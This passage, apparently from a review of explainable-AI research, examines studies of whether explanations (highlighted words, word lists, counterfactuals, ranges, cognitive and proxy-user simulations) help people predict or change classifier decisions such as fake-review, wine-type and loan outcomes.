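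The direct evidence for the list is less certain. Adding it to the imitation's highlights raised test flips from 21.3% to 31.6%. The two published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 5.4 points for this difference, so the gain is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual cut-off for statistical significance. No group saw the list without highlights, so it isn't clear whether the list would work alone.

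The result is consistent with the wine study's design. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose global explanations because people tend to apply the same rules broadly rather than form new ones for each case. The two studies' explainers were about equally faithful, at 88.2% and 90%. In the wine study, the explainer's errors probably prevented many flips. In the hotel study, participants who inserted a listed word and saw no effect could try another within seconds, so unreliable hints did less harm.

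The study doesn't show whether the skill lasts even a day. Each test review came right after two training reviews, so people had seen the list only minutes before.

### Following the highlights without benefiting

Arora and colleagues also checked whether people edited the words that the explanations highlighted. Depending on the explanation, between 32% and 49% of all deletions and substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of words, compared with about 20% if people had chosen words at random. The share was higher for the first edit to each review.

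The LIME group followed its highlights most closely at first, making 67.2% of its first substitutions and 56.8% of its first deletions on highlighted words. LIME's failure therefore wasn't due to people ignoring it. Edits to the words it highlighted contributed less to lowering BERT's confidence than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitation. A high share of edits on highlighted words shows that an explanation directs people's attention, but those words may not be the best ones to edit.

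Even the highlights' effect on attention is hard to measure against a baseline of 20%. People might pick many of the same words without highlights, because those words stand out anyway. A better baseline would be how often the group without explanations edited the words that LIME would have highlighted.

People don't always start with the words highlighted as most important. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues had 43 crowd workers replace single words in film reviews to flip a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative. The workers got live feedback, and colours showed each word's saliency (how much the classifier's confidence would change without that word). In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin found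 almost no tendency to replace the most salient words first (a correlation of −0.05). However, the label was somewhat more likely to flip in reviews where people had replaced more salient words (a correlation of 0.26).

One possible reason is that people already know "dreadful" is negative, so they learned little from the colours, whereas few people know how to recognise a fake hotel review. The workers could also turn the colours off. They had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes for each review, so they went well beyond the obvious words.

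Workers in the film study flipped 86% of reviews when they could swap in any words they liked, but only 49% when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar, even though they did this task last and had more practice by then. Other people then rated the edited reviews, and by their ratings only 58% of these flips had kept the original sentiment. Workers therefore made valid flips for about 28% of reviews (0.49 × 0.58).

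### How this differs from moving one slider

Unlike the wine participants, people in the hotel study could change many words, watch the effect and try again.

With live feedback, participants in the wine task could have found any available flip by slowly dragging each slider from end to end, but a review can be edited in far too many ways to try them all. Given three minutes per review, people with feedback alone flipped only 12% to 15% of the test reviews. Every group had feedback, so the study can't show how much it helped.

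Partial progress also counts in the hotel study, through the drop in confidence. But the same amount of progress can look large or small, depending on where it starts. Classifiers of this kind usually turn an internal score z into a confidence p with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The class changes when z reaches zero, where p is 50%. In the study's sample screen, an edit has lowered the confidence by only 1.3 points, from 98.1% to 96.8%, but z has fallen from 3.94 to 3.41, which is 14% of the way to a flip. The same drop in z just before the flip would lower the confidence from 63% to 50%. Halfway to the flip, the confidence would still be 87.8%, only about 10 points below where it started. An average drop in confidence therefore understates the progress people make on reviews where the classifier starts out very sure.

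Unlike the wine instructions, the hotel instructions restricted changes to a review's meaning more than the size of the edit. A participant could delete a third of a review, as long as the guest's experience stayed the same.

### Newer models and newer explanations

The closest recent study is *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026). Each participant rewrote one short personal story to make a lie detector change its verdict. The detector was a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, that distinguished true stories from invented ones with 78% accuracy. Participants had up to ten attempts and saw the new verdict and confidence after each, but no highlighted words.

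The researchers analysed results from 223 people, after excluding those who failed attention checks and the 70 whose rewrites least matched a summary of the original story. These participants flipped 52.7% of the stories that the detector labelled deceptive and 52.2% of those it labelled truthful. These rates are about four times those of the hotel groups without explanations, but this doesn't show that newer classifiers are easier to fool, because participants here had a single story to work on, typically spent 26 minutes on the study, and could rewrite every sentence.

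To measure how often a rewrite flips the verdict by accident, Pfründer and colleagues also had a language model, Llama 3.3, paraphrase the same stories once without mentioning deception. This flipped the verdict for 35.4% of the stories labelled deceptive but only 0.8% of those labelled truthful. Making a lie look true may therefore take little knowledge of the detector, while the participants' success in making true stories look deceptive is harder to attribute to chance. Participants also used more words about thinking when they wanted a story to seem deceptive, and fewer when they wanted it to seem true. This suggests that people who are poor at spotting lies can still have useful beliefs about how lies are written, so the participants in the hotel study may have had more preconceptions than the researchers expected.

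Accidental flips are a problem with large language models too. *perturber* (2026) gives examples of harmless changes, the kind users could make by mistake, that turned a model's correct multiple-choice answer into a wrong one. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), language models that were good at ranking job applicants still reversed a large fraction of their decisions when a résumé presented the same skills differently. An editing study with such models would need a baseline of aimless rewrites, like Llama's paraphrases, to distinguish users' skill from luck.

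Recent work on language models' own explanations mostly tests whether they help predict the effects of someone else's edits, and the results conflict. Hong and Roth found that the explanations helped people predict a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied odd behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Other language models made the predictions, and the original models' explanations did not help them. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), people edited photos of birds themselves to see how a vision model would respond. Twenty participants found this useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, but their opinions are weaker evidence than a measure of how often people's edits flip the model's decision.

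*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) argues that highlighted words suit tasks where certain words reliably indicate the class, such as judging sentiment. For fake reviews, its participants strongly preferred explanations built around concepts that lay people use themselves. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) had earlier tested whether local explanations such as LIME helped people predict a detector's decisions, and questioned whether they suit complex tasks.

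Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a possible replacement for the word list. They extracted features from inside a neural network that detects AI-written text, had a language model describe each feature in up to 20 words, and built a new detector using only the features with accurate descriptions. On texts like those in its training data, the new detector scored 99.2 and the original network 99.8, where 100 means perfect separation of human and AI texts. A short list of the strongest features could work like the hotel study's 40 words, because it would apply to every text. But it would probably be harder to act on, because a lay user can delete a listed word immediately but would have to find a described writing habit in the text and rewrite the sentence without it.

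## When the explanation is a ready-made counterfactual

Users who are shown weights, rules or highlighted words still have to work out an edit themselves. A counterfactual explanation, such as "With 10.7% alcohol instead of 10%, this wine would have been Type 2", gives them an edit that works for one wine. The interesting question is how well they can then edit the next wine.

Readers might turn the explanation into a rule that wines above 10.7% alcohol are Type 2 and all others are Type 1. Suppose the classifier behaves exactly like the invented weighted sum, and the three attributes vary evenly and independently over their ranges. About 95% of wines above 10.7% alcohol are then Type 2, so this half of the rule works well. But 53% of wines below that level are also Type 2, and the reader would misclassify all of them. The explanation holds for a wine with 0.6 g/L of vinegar taint and 0.6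 g/L of sulphates, but most wines have less taint or more sulphates.

A second counterfactual can help a lot. If it shows that the same wine with 0.7 g/L of sulphates needs only 10.2% alcohol instead of 10.6%, a reader can work out that an extra 0.1 g/L of sulphates makes up for 0.4 percentage points of alcohol. A weights explanation gives this trade-off directly, through the factors 8 and 2. To get it from counterfactuals, the reader has to come across two wines that differ in only one attribute besides alcohol, remember both, and think of comparing them.

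### Trying inputs and seeing better ones

In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) developed an online game to test whether novices learn from counterfactuals. The player is a zookeeper who feeds a pack of aliens without knowing which plants are good for them. In their first study with the game, players who received counterfactuals did better and rated the game as more usable than players who received no explanation.

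The researchers then compared two kinds of counterfactual in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022). Players chose up to six leaves of each of five plants. A model predicted a growth rate between 0 and 2, and the game multiplied the pack's size by that rate. In the model's training data, growth increased with the amount of plant 2, but only if the pack also got one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. The other two plants made no difference. After every second round, players saw their last two choices, each with a counterfactual that would have given a better result.

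The players produced their own inputs, which makes the game more like the wine-editing task than most studies of counterfactual explanations are. But the players could change all five plants at once, wanted a higher number rather than a different class, and saw the result of every choice.

One group received the closest counterfactual, the smallest change to their own choice that would have led to a better result. The other group received "plausible" counterfactuals, which had to be combinations from the model's training data. Many designers of explanations add this kind of restriction to avoid suggesting cases that could never occur. The researchers recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk and kept 74 after checks on attention and effort, 40 with the closest counterfactuals and 34 with the plausible ones. Over 12 rounds, players with the closest counterfactuals built up larger packs than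 those with the plausible ones, and the difference was significant in the last two rounds. The researchers had expected the restriction to help players.

Pack size exaggerates differences late in the game, because growth compounds. Starting from ten aliens, a player with a steady growth rate of 1.1 ends with about 31, and one with a rate of 1.2 ends with about 89. So the gap in the last rounds may reflect only slightly better choices.

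The plausible counterfactuals also weren't more realistic in any way that a player could notice. The researchers took a random sample of all possible combinations of plants as training data, then thinned it out so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. In effect, the experiment compared near counterfactuals with more distant ones. Plausible counterfactuals might do better with real wines, where some combinations of values hardly ever occur.

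Players with larger packs didn't know more about the plants, at least not in a form they could report. When asked which plants mattered, the group with the closest counterfactuals judged 2.85 of the five correctly on average, which isn't significantly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The other group judged 3.21 correctly, which is better than guessing, though the two groups didn't differ significantly. Players in either group could improve by copying the suggested choice in the next round without knowing why it was better, so a growing pack is weak evidence of understanding.

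People might learn more if they could control which counterfactuals they see. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tested this with 64 students in Karlsruhe. The students spent 30 minutes exploring ten cases from an artificial dataset with attributes called A to E. For each case, they could have the computer generate ten counterfactuals at a time, as often as they liked. One group could set sliders that made an attribute more or less likely to change, or excluded it. The computer set the sliders at random for another group and kept them fixed for the rest.

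Earlier studies often compared an interactive display with a static one that contained less information, so any benefit could have come from the extra information. In this study, even the students with fixed settings could request unlimited new counterfactuals.

Afterwards, the students named the attributes that affected the outcome, predicted the class of three new cases, and, for each of two others, picked from a list the change most likely to flip the class. They didn't make any edits themselves. The average score out of ten was 7.7 with either fixed or random settings and 7.4 with control over the sliders, and these differences weren't significant. The students with control had explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings. They reported more frustration, and rated their understanding of the algorithm at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the fixed group.

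With only about 21 students per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point. It also had no group without counterfactuals, so it can't show how much the students learned from them. The participants, whom Kölmel and colleagues call non-experts, were all studying technical subjects, about half of them computer science. People with less technical training would probably find the sliders at least as demanding.

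### Predicting the next decision

Most experiments with counterfactual explanations ask people to predict decisions, not change them. In the drink-driving study by Warren and colleagues, participants judged whether each of 40 people was over the limit and saw an app's decision after each answer. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. A second group read a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a control group saw only the decision. All three groups then judged 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

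Because the explanations appeared only after each answer, they could help only with later cases. Over both phases, participants were right 63.6% of the time with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group, by fewer than two correct answers in 40, but the difference from the causal group was not significant.

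Participants who read counterfactual explanations were more satisfied with them than those who read causal ones (27.8 against 22.8 on a summed scale) and trusted the app more (26.2 against 20.2). But counterfactuals had hardly any advantage in participants' predictions, so ratings alone would have overstated their benefit.

The explanations don't seem to be why participants did better with categorical attributes than with continuous ones. All three groups showed this difference and improved with practice only on the categorical attributes. Accuracy also tended to be lower for attributes with more distinct values, which supports the simpler account that there is more to learn about continuous attributes.

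The selection of cases may also help explain the finding. For the gender cases, the researchers picked people whose result would flip if their gender changed. The standard formula gives women a higher blood alcohol level than otherwise identical men, so every woman picked must have been over the limit and every man under it. The same goes for empty and full stomachs. In these cases, participants could get the right answer from a single attribute, and the instructions in the second phase even named it. They had no such shortcut with weight, because a person of 75 kg could be on either side of the limit. The finding may therefore reflect the cases in this study more than categorical attributes in general.

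The same shortcut shows how readers can generalize too far from an example. Someone who concludes from several explanations that women are over the limit and men are under it will do well on cases chosen like this, but outside the experiment they would misjudge every woman who had drunk nothing.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, used the drink-driving app in four experiments and added an unfamiliar app that decides whether a chemical is safe to handle. The chemical cases were the drink-driving cases with new labels, such as pH in place of units of alcohol. Participants rated how helpful 16 explanations were, then judged 16 new cases without explanations. The counterfactuals gave a direction but no number, as in "if she had drunk more units of alcohol".

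In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the app's decisions. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but their predictions were equally accurate with both. Accuracy was 66% for drink-driving and 56% for chemicals. For chemicals, that is nine correct answers out of 16, one more than guessing would give. With the chemicals, as with the wines, people had only the examples to go on, and they learned very little from 16 of them. All the cases were close to the limit, which made them hard. Every group got explanations, so the experiments compare two wordings of an explanation and can't show whether either one helped.

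In the second experiment, 173 people answered questions about what they would do themselves, such as whether they would be prepared to drive if the details on the screen were their own. Participants who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app more often than those who had read causal explanations. The other three experiments showed no such advantage. Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactuals are especially useful when people reason about their own actions.

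Much of the counterfactual group's advantage seems to come from less caution rather than a better grasp of the app's decisions. When the app's answer was "under the limit" or "safe", people who had read counterfactuals agreed with it about 15 percentage points more often, judging by the midpoint of the published confidence interval. When the answer was "over the limit" or "not safe", they agreed about 8 points less often. Both differences mean more willingness to go ahead, by about 12 points overall, while agreement with the app was only about 3.5 points higher. Less caution isn't obviously an improvement when the decision is whether to drive after drinking.

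### Finding other changes that would work

A single counterfactual gives one change that flips the decision. People often need to know what else would work, because they can't reach the suggested values exactly or the change doesn't suit their circumstances.

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that give a range for each attribute instead of a single value. The classifier is certain to approve any combination of values within these ranges. For the example wine, the ranges could be 11% to 12% alcohol, 0.5 to 0.6 g/L of vinegar taint and 0.6 to 0.7 g/L of sulphates. Even the least favourable combination scores 0.8, so every wine within the ranges is Type 2. Some wines outside the ranges would also be Type 2. For example, raising the alcohol to 10.7% and changing nothing else would be enough.

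The 252 participants, recruited on Prolific, saw rejected loan applications with either ranges or single values. With the explanation still on the screen, they answered 12 questions of three kinds:

- which of three changes was most likely to get the application approved
- whether the classifier would approve a new application
- which attribute of an approved application was most likely to cause a rejection if it changed slightly

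Participants judged changes and predicted classes but never chose their own values. Those shown ranges averaged 9.2 correct answers, compared with 5.5 for those shown single values. Guessing would probably yield a little over four, so the single-value group learned surprisingly little that they could use.

Participants' accounts suggest why. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 described relying on how close or similar an application was to the example. This can easily go wrong near the classifier's boundary. A wine with 10.55% alcohol is close to the suggested 10.7% but stays in Type 1, while one with 12% is further away and becomes Type 2. With ranges, participants didn't have to decide how close was close enough, and 59 of 127 described checking whether the values fell inside them.

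The comparison isn't entirely even, since the ranges contained more information and often gave the answer to the question. It shows that lay users can read and apply ranges, which is useful for someone who wants a loan, but not that they understand the classifier any better outside those ranges. The form of the explanation mattered less. Tables, sentences and diagrams led to similar scores, though people needed 8.2 minutes for the questions with sentences and 6.0 with diagrams.

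In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025), participants produced edits that could involve several attributes. They acted as career advisers to students whose internship applications an algorithm had rejected. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills. Participants chose up to four courses, each adding one star, and tried to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible.

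For some students, the explanation was a counterfactual, an improved set of stars that the algorithm would have accepted. Others saw a ranked list of the three most important skills, similar to the reason codes lenders use to explain credit decisions. The algorithm had no information about the course timetable. In half of the tasks, the timetable let students finish the counterfactual's suggested courses in two semesters. In the other half, those courses took three semesters, although a different plan would have taken only two.

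In the first experiment, with 100 participants, 78.5% of the plans based on counterfactuals succeeded, compared with 77.2% of those based on lists. Anyone who copied the counterfactual exactly would have succeeded every time, so some participants must have misread it or tried to improve on it.

The timetable made a bigger difference. When it didn't suit the counterfactual, successful plans took 2.90 semesters on average with counterfactuals and 2.47 with lists, because most people followed the suggestion and accepted the delay. When the timetable did suit it, plans made with counterfactuals were slightly faster, at 2.00 semesters against 2.08 with lists.

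The algorithm's formula shows how a list can help people find another plan. A star in the most important skill added 0.8 to the score, compared with 0.5 in the second, 0.3 in the third and 0.2 in the last, so one star in the top skill was worth as much as one in the second plus one in the third. Participants didn't see these numbers, but someone who knows the order can guess that two less important courses might replace an important one that starts too late. A single counterfactual doesn't show which changes can replace each other, although a few participants tried to infer this from the size of the suggested improvements.

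Upadhyay and colleagues then looked for something better than the list. Adding how much each skill mattered made no significant improvement. Showing two counterfactuals instead of one led to more acceptances than the list did, but the plans still took longer when the timetable was unfavourable. Participants liked the plain list least in all three experiments, so their preferences again poorly predicted how well they did.

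### Confusing the model with the world

The loan and internship studies both treat a counterfactual as advice. This is safe only if the decision-maker will use the same model again and the person merely wants a different decision from it. Someone who wants the predicted outcome itself needs to know what causes it, and a classifier's prediction may depend on attributes that don't cause it.

The salary study by Tešić and Hahn, in which participants only gave ratings, separates these two kinds of belief. The 93 people in the first experiment said what they would recommend to their friend Tom and rated how strongly they expected each factor to go together with a high salary. Those who knew the AI's prediction expected a stronger connection than a group that heard nothing about an AI. Reading counterfactuals as well did not change these expectations further, but it did change the recommendations,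 which suggests that the counterfactuals made the factors look like causes rather than better predictors.

Some of the factors, such as renting a penthouse or getting expensive haircuts, are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one. A model can use them to make good predictions, but Tom won't earn more by going to a more expensive hairdresser. People still took the counterfactuals as a reason to act, even though the wording was explicit that "the AI system would have predicted" a higher salary.

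The size of this effect in ordinary use is uncertain. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and made every factor, however absurd, raise the predicted salary. Participants also had nothing at stake when recommending an office plant to an imaginary friend. In a second experiment, telling participants that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the effect. A short notice like this is easy to add to an explanation, but it doesn't help people find out which suggested changes would really work.

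This mistake does little harm in a test that only measures editing. A participant who wrongly believes that alcohol improves wine can still move the slider in the direction that flips the classifier's decision. The opposite mistake, using beliefs about the world to predict the model, does more harm.

Celar and Byrne's last two experiments show how persistent such beliefs can be. They reversed every decision and explanation, so that drinking fewer units now put a person over the limit. In one experiment, 184 people saw 16 of these examples and then predicted the app's decisions about new cases. They were right about only 42% of the drink-driving cases, which is worse than guessing, and 52% of the chemical cases. They could have beaten chance on drink-driving by reversing their own judgements. Yet they were more confident about drink-driving than about chemicals, and counterfactuals were no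 better than causal explanations at helping them follow the reversed rules.

In the other experiment, 186 people made their own decisions and agreed with the reversed app in 43% of the drink-driving cases and 53% of the chemical ones. Low agreement is reassuring here, since someone who has drunk a lot shouldn't drive just because a faulty app approves. Relying on common sense can thus protect people from a bad model, but it can also prevent them from predicting what the model will do.

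Real classifiers are rarely wrong about everything, but some of their individual patterns can seem backwards. In the loan study by VanNostrand and colleagues, some applicants could get approval by asking for a larger loan. Sixty-nine of the 252 participants were confused about why the explanations suggested particular values, and some called the suggestions illogical. They could see what the example recommended but had trouble accepting it, which makes them less likely to use the same pattern on the next application. The neutral labels in the wine study probably prevented this conflict, since few people have expectations about a Type 2 wine.

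## Computer models that stand in for users

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM (Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model), a computer model of the participants in their online experiment, to investigate the reasoning behind the participants' edits. Its simulated users get the same explanations as the participants and edit the same kinds of cases. The researchers also want designers to be able to try out explanations on simulated users before recruiting real ones.

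### How CoXAM produces an edit

Each simulated user has a memory based on ACT-R, an established theory of how people think. With a weights explanation, the memory holds one item per factor. A decision tree takes more items, because each test has separate items for its attribute, its threshold and the branches below it. A simulated user can therefore remember that the tree tests sulphates but forget the threshold.

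Whether the user recalls an item depends on its activation, A. The formula is the one for repeated changes, with a penalty for mismatches:

A = ln(Σⱼ 1/√tⱼ) − m + e

Here tⱼ is the time since the item's jth use, m is the number of details in which the item differs from what the user is trying to recall, and e is random noise. The user recalls the item with the highest activation if that activation exceeds a retrieval threshold, κ, and otherwise recalls nothing. An item's activation fades because each 1/√tⱼ shrinks with time.

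The formula can also make the user recall the wrong threshold. Suppose a tree compares alcohol with 11 at the root and with 9.8 further down, and the user is trying to recall 9.8, which they have used once, 70 seconds ago. Leaving out the noise, the activation of 9.8 is −2.12. The user has needed 11 more often, 10, 40, 70 and 100 seconds ago, which gives it an activation of −0.37. Subtracting 1 because 11 belongs to the wrong test leaves −1.37, which is still higher than the activation of 9.8. The user therefore recalls 11 if κ is −2, and neither threshold if κ is −1.

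The editing strategies are the ones students described while thinking aloud, with the two threshold strategies combined. Each strategy outputs an attribute and a change to its value.

A controller, in this case a small neural network, picks the strategy for each wine or mushroom. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts to a numerical reward. The reward is the value of the chosen strategy, s:

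V(s) = U(s) − γ × T(s)

U(s) is the probability that the edit flips the classifier's decision, and T(s) is the expected time in seconds. The opportunity cost, γ, is how much chance of success the user would give up to save one second. The researchers assumed that reading an item takes one second and a calculation takes two.

Suppose that weighing up the attributes takes 10 seconds and works half the time, while repeating an earlier change takes 1 second and works 21% of the time. A patient user with γ = 0.01 does better by weighing up the attributes, which has a value of 0.40, compared with 0.20 for repeating. If the user is impatient, with γ = 0.05, the values fall to 0 and 0.16, so repeating is better.

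The controller's inputs include the user's parameters and a record of how well each strategy has worked so far. The researchers first trained it on four other datasets so that simulated users would start with some idea of what tends to work, as people presumably do.

To match CoXAM to real people, they fitted three parameters to each participant's 40 edits:

- the retrieval threshold κ, where a higher value means more forgetting
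- the opportunity cost γ, where a higher value favours quick strategies
- the margin ε, where a higher value means larger changes

The fitting procedure searched for values that maximized the probability of the participant's attribute choices and kept the simulated changes close in size to the real ones.

### How well the simulated edits match people's

The researchers compared the accuracy of simulated and real users in 12 conditions (two datasets, three kinds of explanation, and the explanation visible or hidden). For editing, the correlation was .72 and the root-mean-square error was 5.49 percentage points. For prediction, where a parameter for noisy judgement replaced the margin, the correlation was .91 and the error was 1.8 points.

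A correlation of .72 means that simulated accuracy accounts for about half of the variation between conditions (0.72² ≈ 0.52), compared with 83% for prediction. The correlation is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about .25 to .92 if the 12 data points were independent, but they aren't fully independent because the same people edited with and without the explanation. With an error of 5.49 points, CoXAM can reproduce the 16.8-point gap between weights and rules on wines, but it can't reliably predict differences of a few points.

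Editing is, unsurprisingly, harder to simulate than prediction, because a prediction is a choice between two classes, while an edit involves an attribute, a direction and a distance. The researchers also fitted the editing parameters to the attributes and distances people chose, not to whether the edits worked, so success is a slightly more independent check for editing than for prediction.

They tested the choice of attribute separately, against two simpler models. One gives all six attributes the same probability. The other uses SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the attributes, and gives each attribute a probability in proportion to its average importance to the neural network. The researchers scored each model by its negative log-likelihood:

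NLL = −Σ ln p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the attribute the person actually picked, and a lower score is better. Random choice has p = 1/6 every time, which gives 40 × ln 6 ≈ 71.7 for 40 edits. CoXAM scored between 35.6 and 51.8. Converting the scores back into a typical probability per edit (a geometric mean) makes them easier to compare:

| Group | Random choice | Global SHAP | CoXAM |
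|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, rules | 17% | 35% | 41% |
| Wine, weights | 17% | 24% | 27% |
| Wine, mixed | 17% | 25% | 32% |
| Mushrooms, rules | 17% | 29% | 32% |
| Mushrooms, weights | 17% | 25% | 28% |
| Mushrooms, mixed | 17% | 28% | 31% |

CoXAM did best in every group, but mostly by only a few points over SHAP. It also had the advantage of parameters fitted to each person's own edits, while the SHAP model had no fitted parameters. The usual correction is the Bayesian information criterion, which doubles the NLL and adds a penalty of ln 40 ≈ 3.7 for each fitted parameter. The paper's figures for prediction include this penalty for CoXAM, but its figures for editing are exactly twice the NLL, so they omit it. Adding the 11 points for three parameters leaves CoXAM ahead of SHAP in only two of the six groups, the rules and mixed groups on wines. One could argue that the margin shouldn't count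 as a parameter here because it mainly affects distance. With a penalty for two parameters, CoXAM stays ahead in all six groups, but by less than two points in four of them, a negligible difference on this scale.

### What the fitted model implies

CoXAM also gives a success rate for each strategy. These rates describe simulated edits. The researchers didn't observe which strategies the 340 participants used. With the explanation visible, the simulated edits flipped the classifier's and the explainer's decisions this often:

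| Strategy | Wine, classifier | Wine, explainer | Mushrooms, classifier | Mushrooms, explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating an earlier change | 20.9% | 31.4% | 32.7% | 43.0% |
| Inverse calculation | 47.3% | 57.0% | 48.9% | 69.5% |
| Inverse feature attribution | 50.3% | 55.8% | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Crossing a threshold | 33.2% | 61.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |

Calculating with the factors did no better overall than relying on a rough impression of them. The 57.0% for inverse calculation on wines looks too low, since correct arithmetic always flips the explainer's decision if the slider has enough room. Simulated users choose attributes by the size of their factors and ignore the sliders' ranges, so they may often have chosen one with too little room. If the program uses the formula as printed, in which the margin is sometimes applied in the wrong direction, some edits will also have been slightly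 too small to flip the decision.

According to the fitted model, people in the rules group repeated an earlier change in about 43% of their edits, although this was the least successful strategy. The value formula may explain why. For a user with γ = 0.02 and the invented times used earlier, an edit based on an impression of the factors has a value of 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 with weights, compared with 0.21 − 0.02 = 0.19 for repeating a change. With rules, crossing a threshold has a value of only 0.33 − 0.20 = 0.13. The same person would therefore rely on an impression of the factors with weights but repeat an earlier change with rules.

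But repetition explains only a small part of the rules group's poor results. In the wine simulations, averaged over visible and hidden explanations, repeating a change succeeded about 23% of the time and crossing a threshold about 31%. With 43% of edits repeating a change and 57% crossing a threshold, the overall success rate is 27.6%, close to the 26.8% that people in the rules group achieved. Without any repetition, simulated users would have reached only 31%, still far below the 43.6% of people in the weights group. So if CoXAM is right, a designer would gain more from a tree with better thresholds than from persuading people to try harder.

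Increasing the margin raised success more than changing either of the other two parameters. The retrieval threshold had little effect, even for crossing thresholds. The researchers take this to mean that participants had largely learned the explanation during the 40 predictions.

### From a good fit to a real mental process

Some evidence suggests that CoXAM resembles what people do. Its strategies come from students' own descriptions, and one set of memory rules handles both explanations and both tasks. But a model can reproduce people's edits without reproducing their reasoning.

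The main difficulty is that different strategies can lead to the same edit. A participant with the invented tree who raises a wine's alcohol from 10% to 10.7% may have meant to cross the 10.5% threshold by 0.2, or may have repeated a 0.7 increase from an earlier wine. Someone who always crosses the root threshold always changes alcohol, which looks a lot like habit. The 43% figure depends on how CoXAM separates these possibilities, and the recorded edits alone aren't enough to confirm that it does so correctly.

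The researchers also tested the model on the same edits they had used to fit it. Fitting the parameters to a person's first 20 edits and predicting the other 20 would be a harder test. An even harder test would be to predict a person's edits using κ and γ from the prediction task, since a person's forgetfulness and impatience should be similar in both tasks.

Another problem is that the controller gets feedback that participants didn't have. Its reward depends on whether edits flip the classifier's decision, and its inputs include each strategy's success rate. Participants may have had a general sense of which strategies were promising, but they couldn't have learned that crossing thresholds failed more often on wines than on mushrooms.

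The competing models were weak too. In the prediction task, tossing a coin would give an NLL of 40 × ln 2 ≈ 27.7, and eight of the 14 scores for CoXAM's competitors were worse than that. For editing, the obvious competitor is a model that uses only how often each person changes each attribute. If someone changes alcohol in 30 of 40 trials and spreads the other ten evenly over the remaining attributes, such a model gets an NLL of 38.6, not far from CoXAM's average of 35.6 for rules on wines. Comparing CoXAM with this model would show how much the memory and the controller add.

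Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM to form hypotheses, and say that studies with real users must follow. Researchers could easily check the claim about repetition by asking people, after some edits, how they chose them. They could also put people under time pressure, which should increase repetition if people really do trade success for speed.

### Proxy users trained on the right answers

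In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a machine-learning model to stand in for users, giving it the information that participants would see, together with the right answers. The model doesn't imitate people's thinking. If it can't answer new questions, the explanation probably doesn't contain the necessary information, so there is little point in testing it on people.

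One of their tasks was to judge a change. Each question gave a case with two attributes and a model's output, and asked whether the output would rise if a particular attribute rose. Every question involved a different model, so the proxy couldn't simply memorise how one of them behaved. The researchers also gave the task to 80 people on Mechanical Turk, 20 for each kind of explanation, who practised on 15 questions and then answered 15 more:

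| Explanation | Proxy, 4 training examples | Proxy, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.9% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 56.3% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Additive model (one curve per attribute) | 56.0% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 52.1% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The proxy's results correctly showed that LIME was the most useful explanation, but its accuracy did not predict people's accuracy. With LIME, the proxy made almost no mistakes, while people's results varied widely. The researchers think that many participants, but not all, worked out how to use LIME.

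A proxy model can show that an explanation is uninformative but not that it is misleading, because the proxy learns from the right answers and does not start with the misreadings people bring. For example, a positive SHAP value means that an attribute contributed to a higher output, but people can easily take it to mean that raising the attribute further would raise the output again. People who saw SHAP values did slightly worse than guessing, though not significantly worse than people without an explanation.

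*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied the same method to fraud detection. Like an earlier study with real users, it found no difference between three explanation methods. This match is weak support for the method, because small samples often miss real differences. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) concluded that such simulations can't yet replace people, because cognitive biases and other factors affect human decisions, and it called for more work on modelling human thinking.

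*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* gives its proxy users some human limits. Each is a decision tree two levels deep that learns from ten examples and rounds numbers to one significant figure. The researchers used these proxies to predict which explanations would help, then tested the predictions with 156 people.

In the task closest to the wine study, participants judged whether an alien's medical risk would go up or down after one measurement changed. The risk score followed a steady trend with small wiggles. An explanation that describes the score exactly at one point may capture only a wiggle and suggest the wrong direction for a larger change. The simulations therefore favoured explanations that vary little between cases, even if they are less exact.

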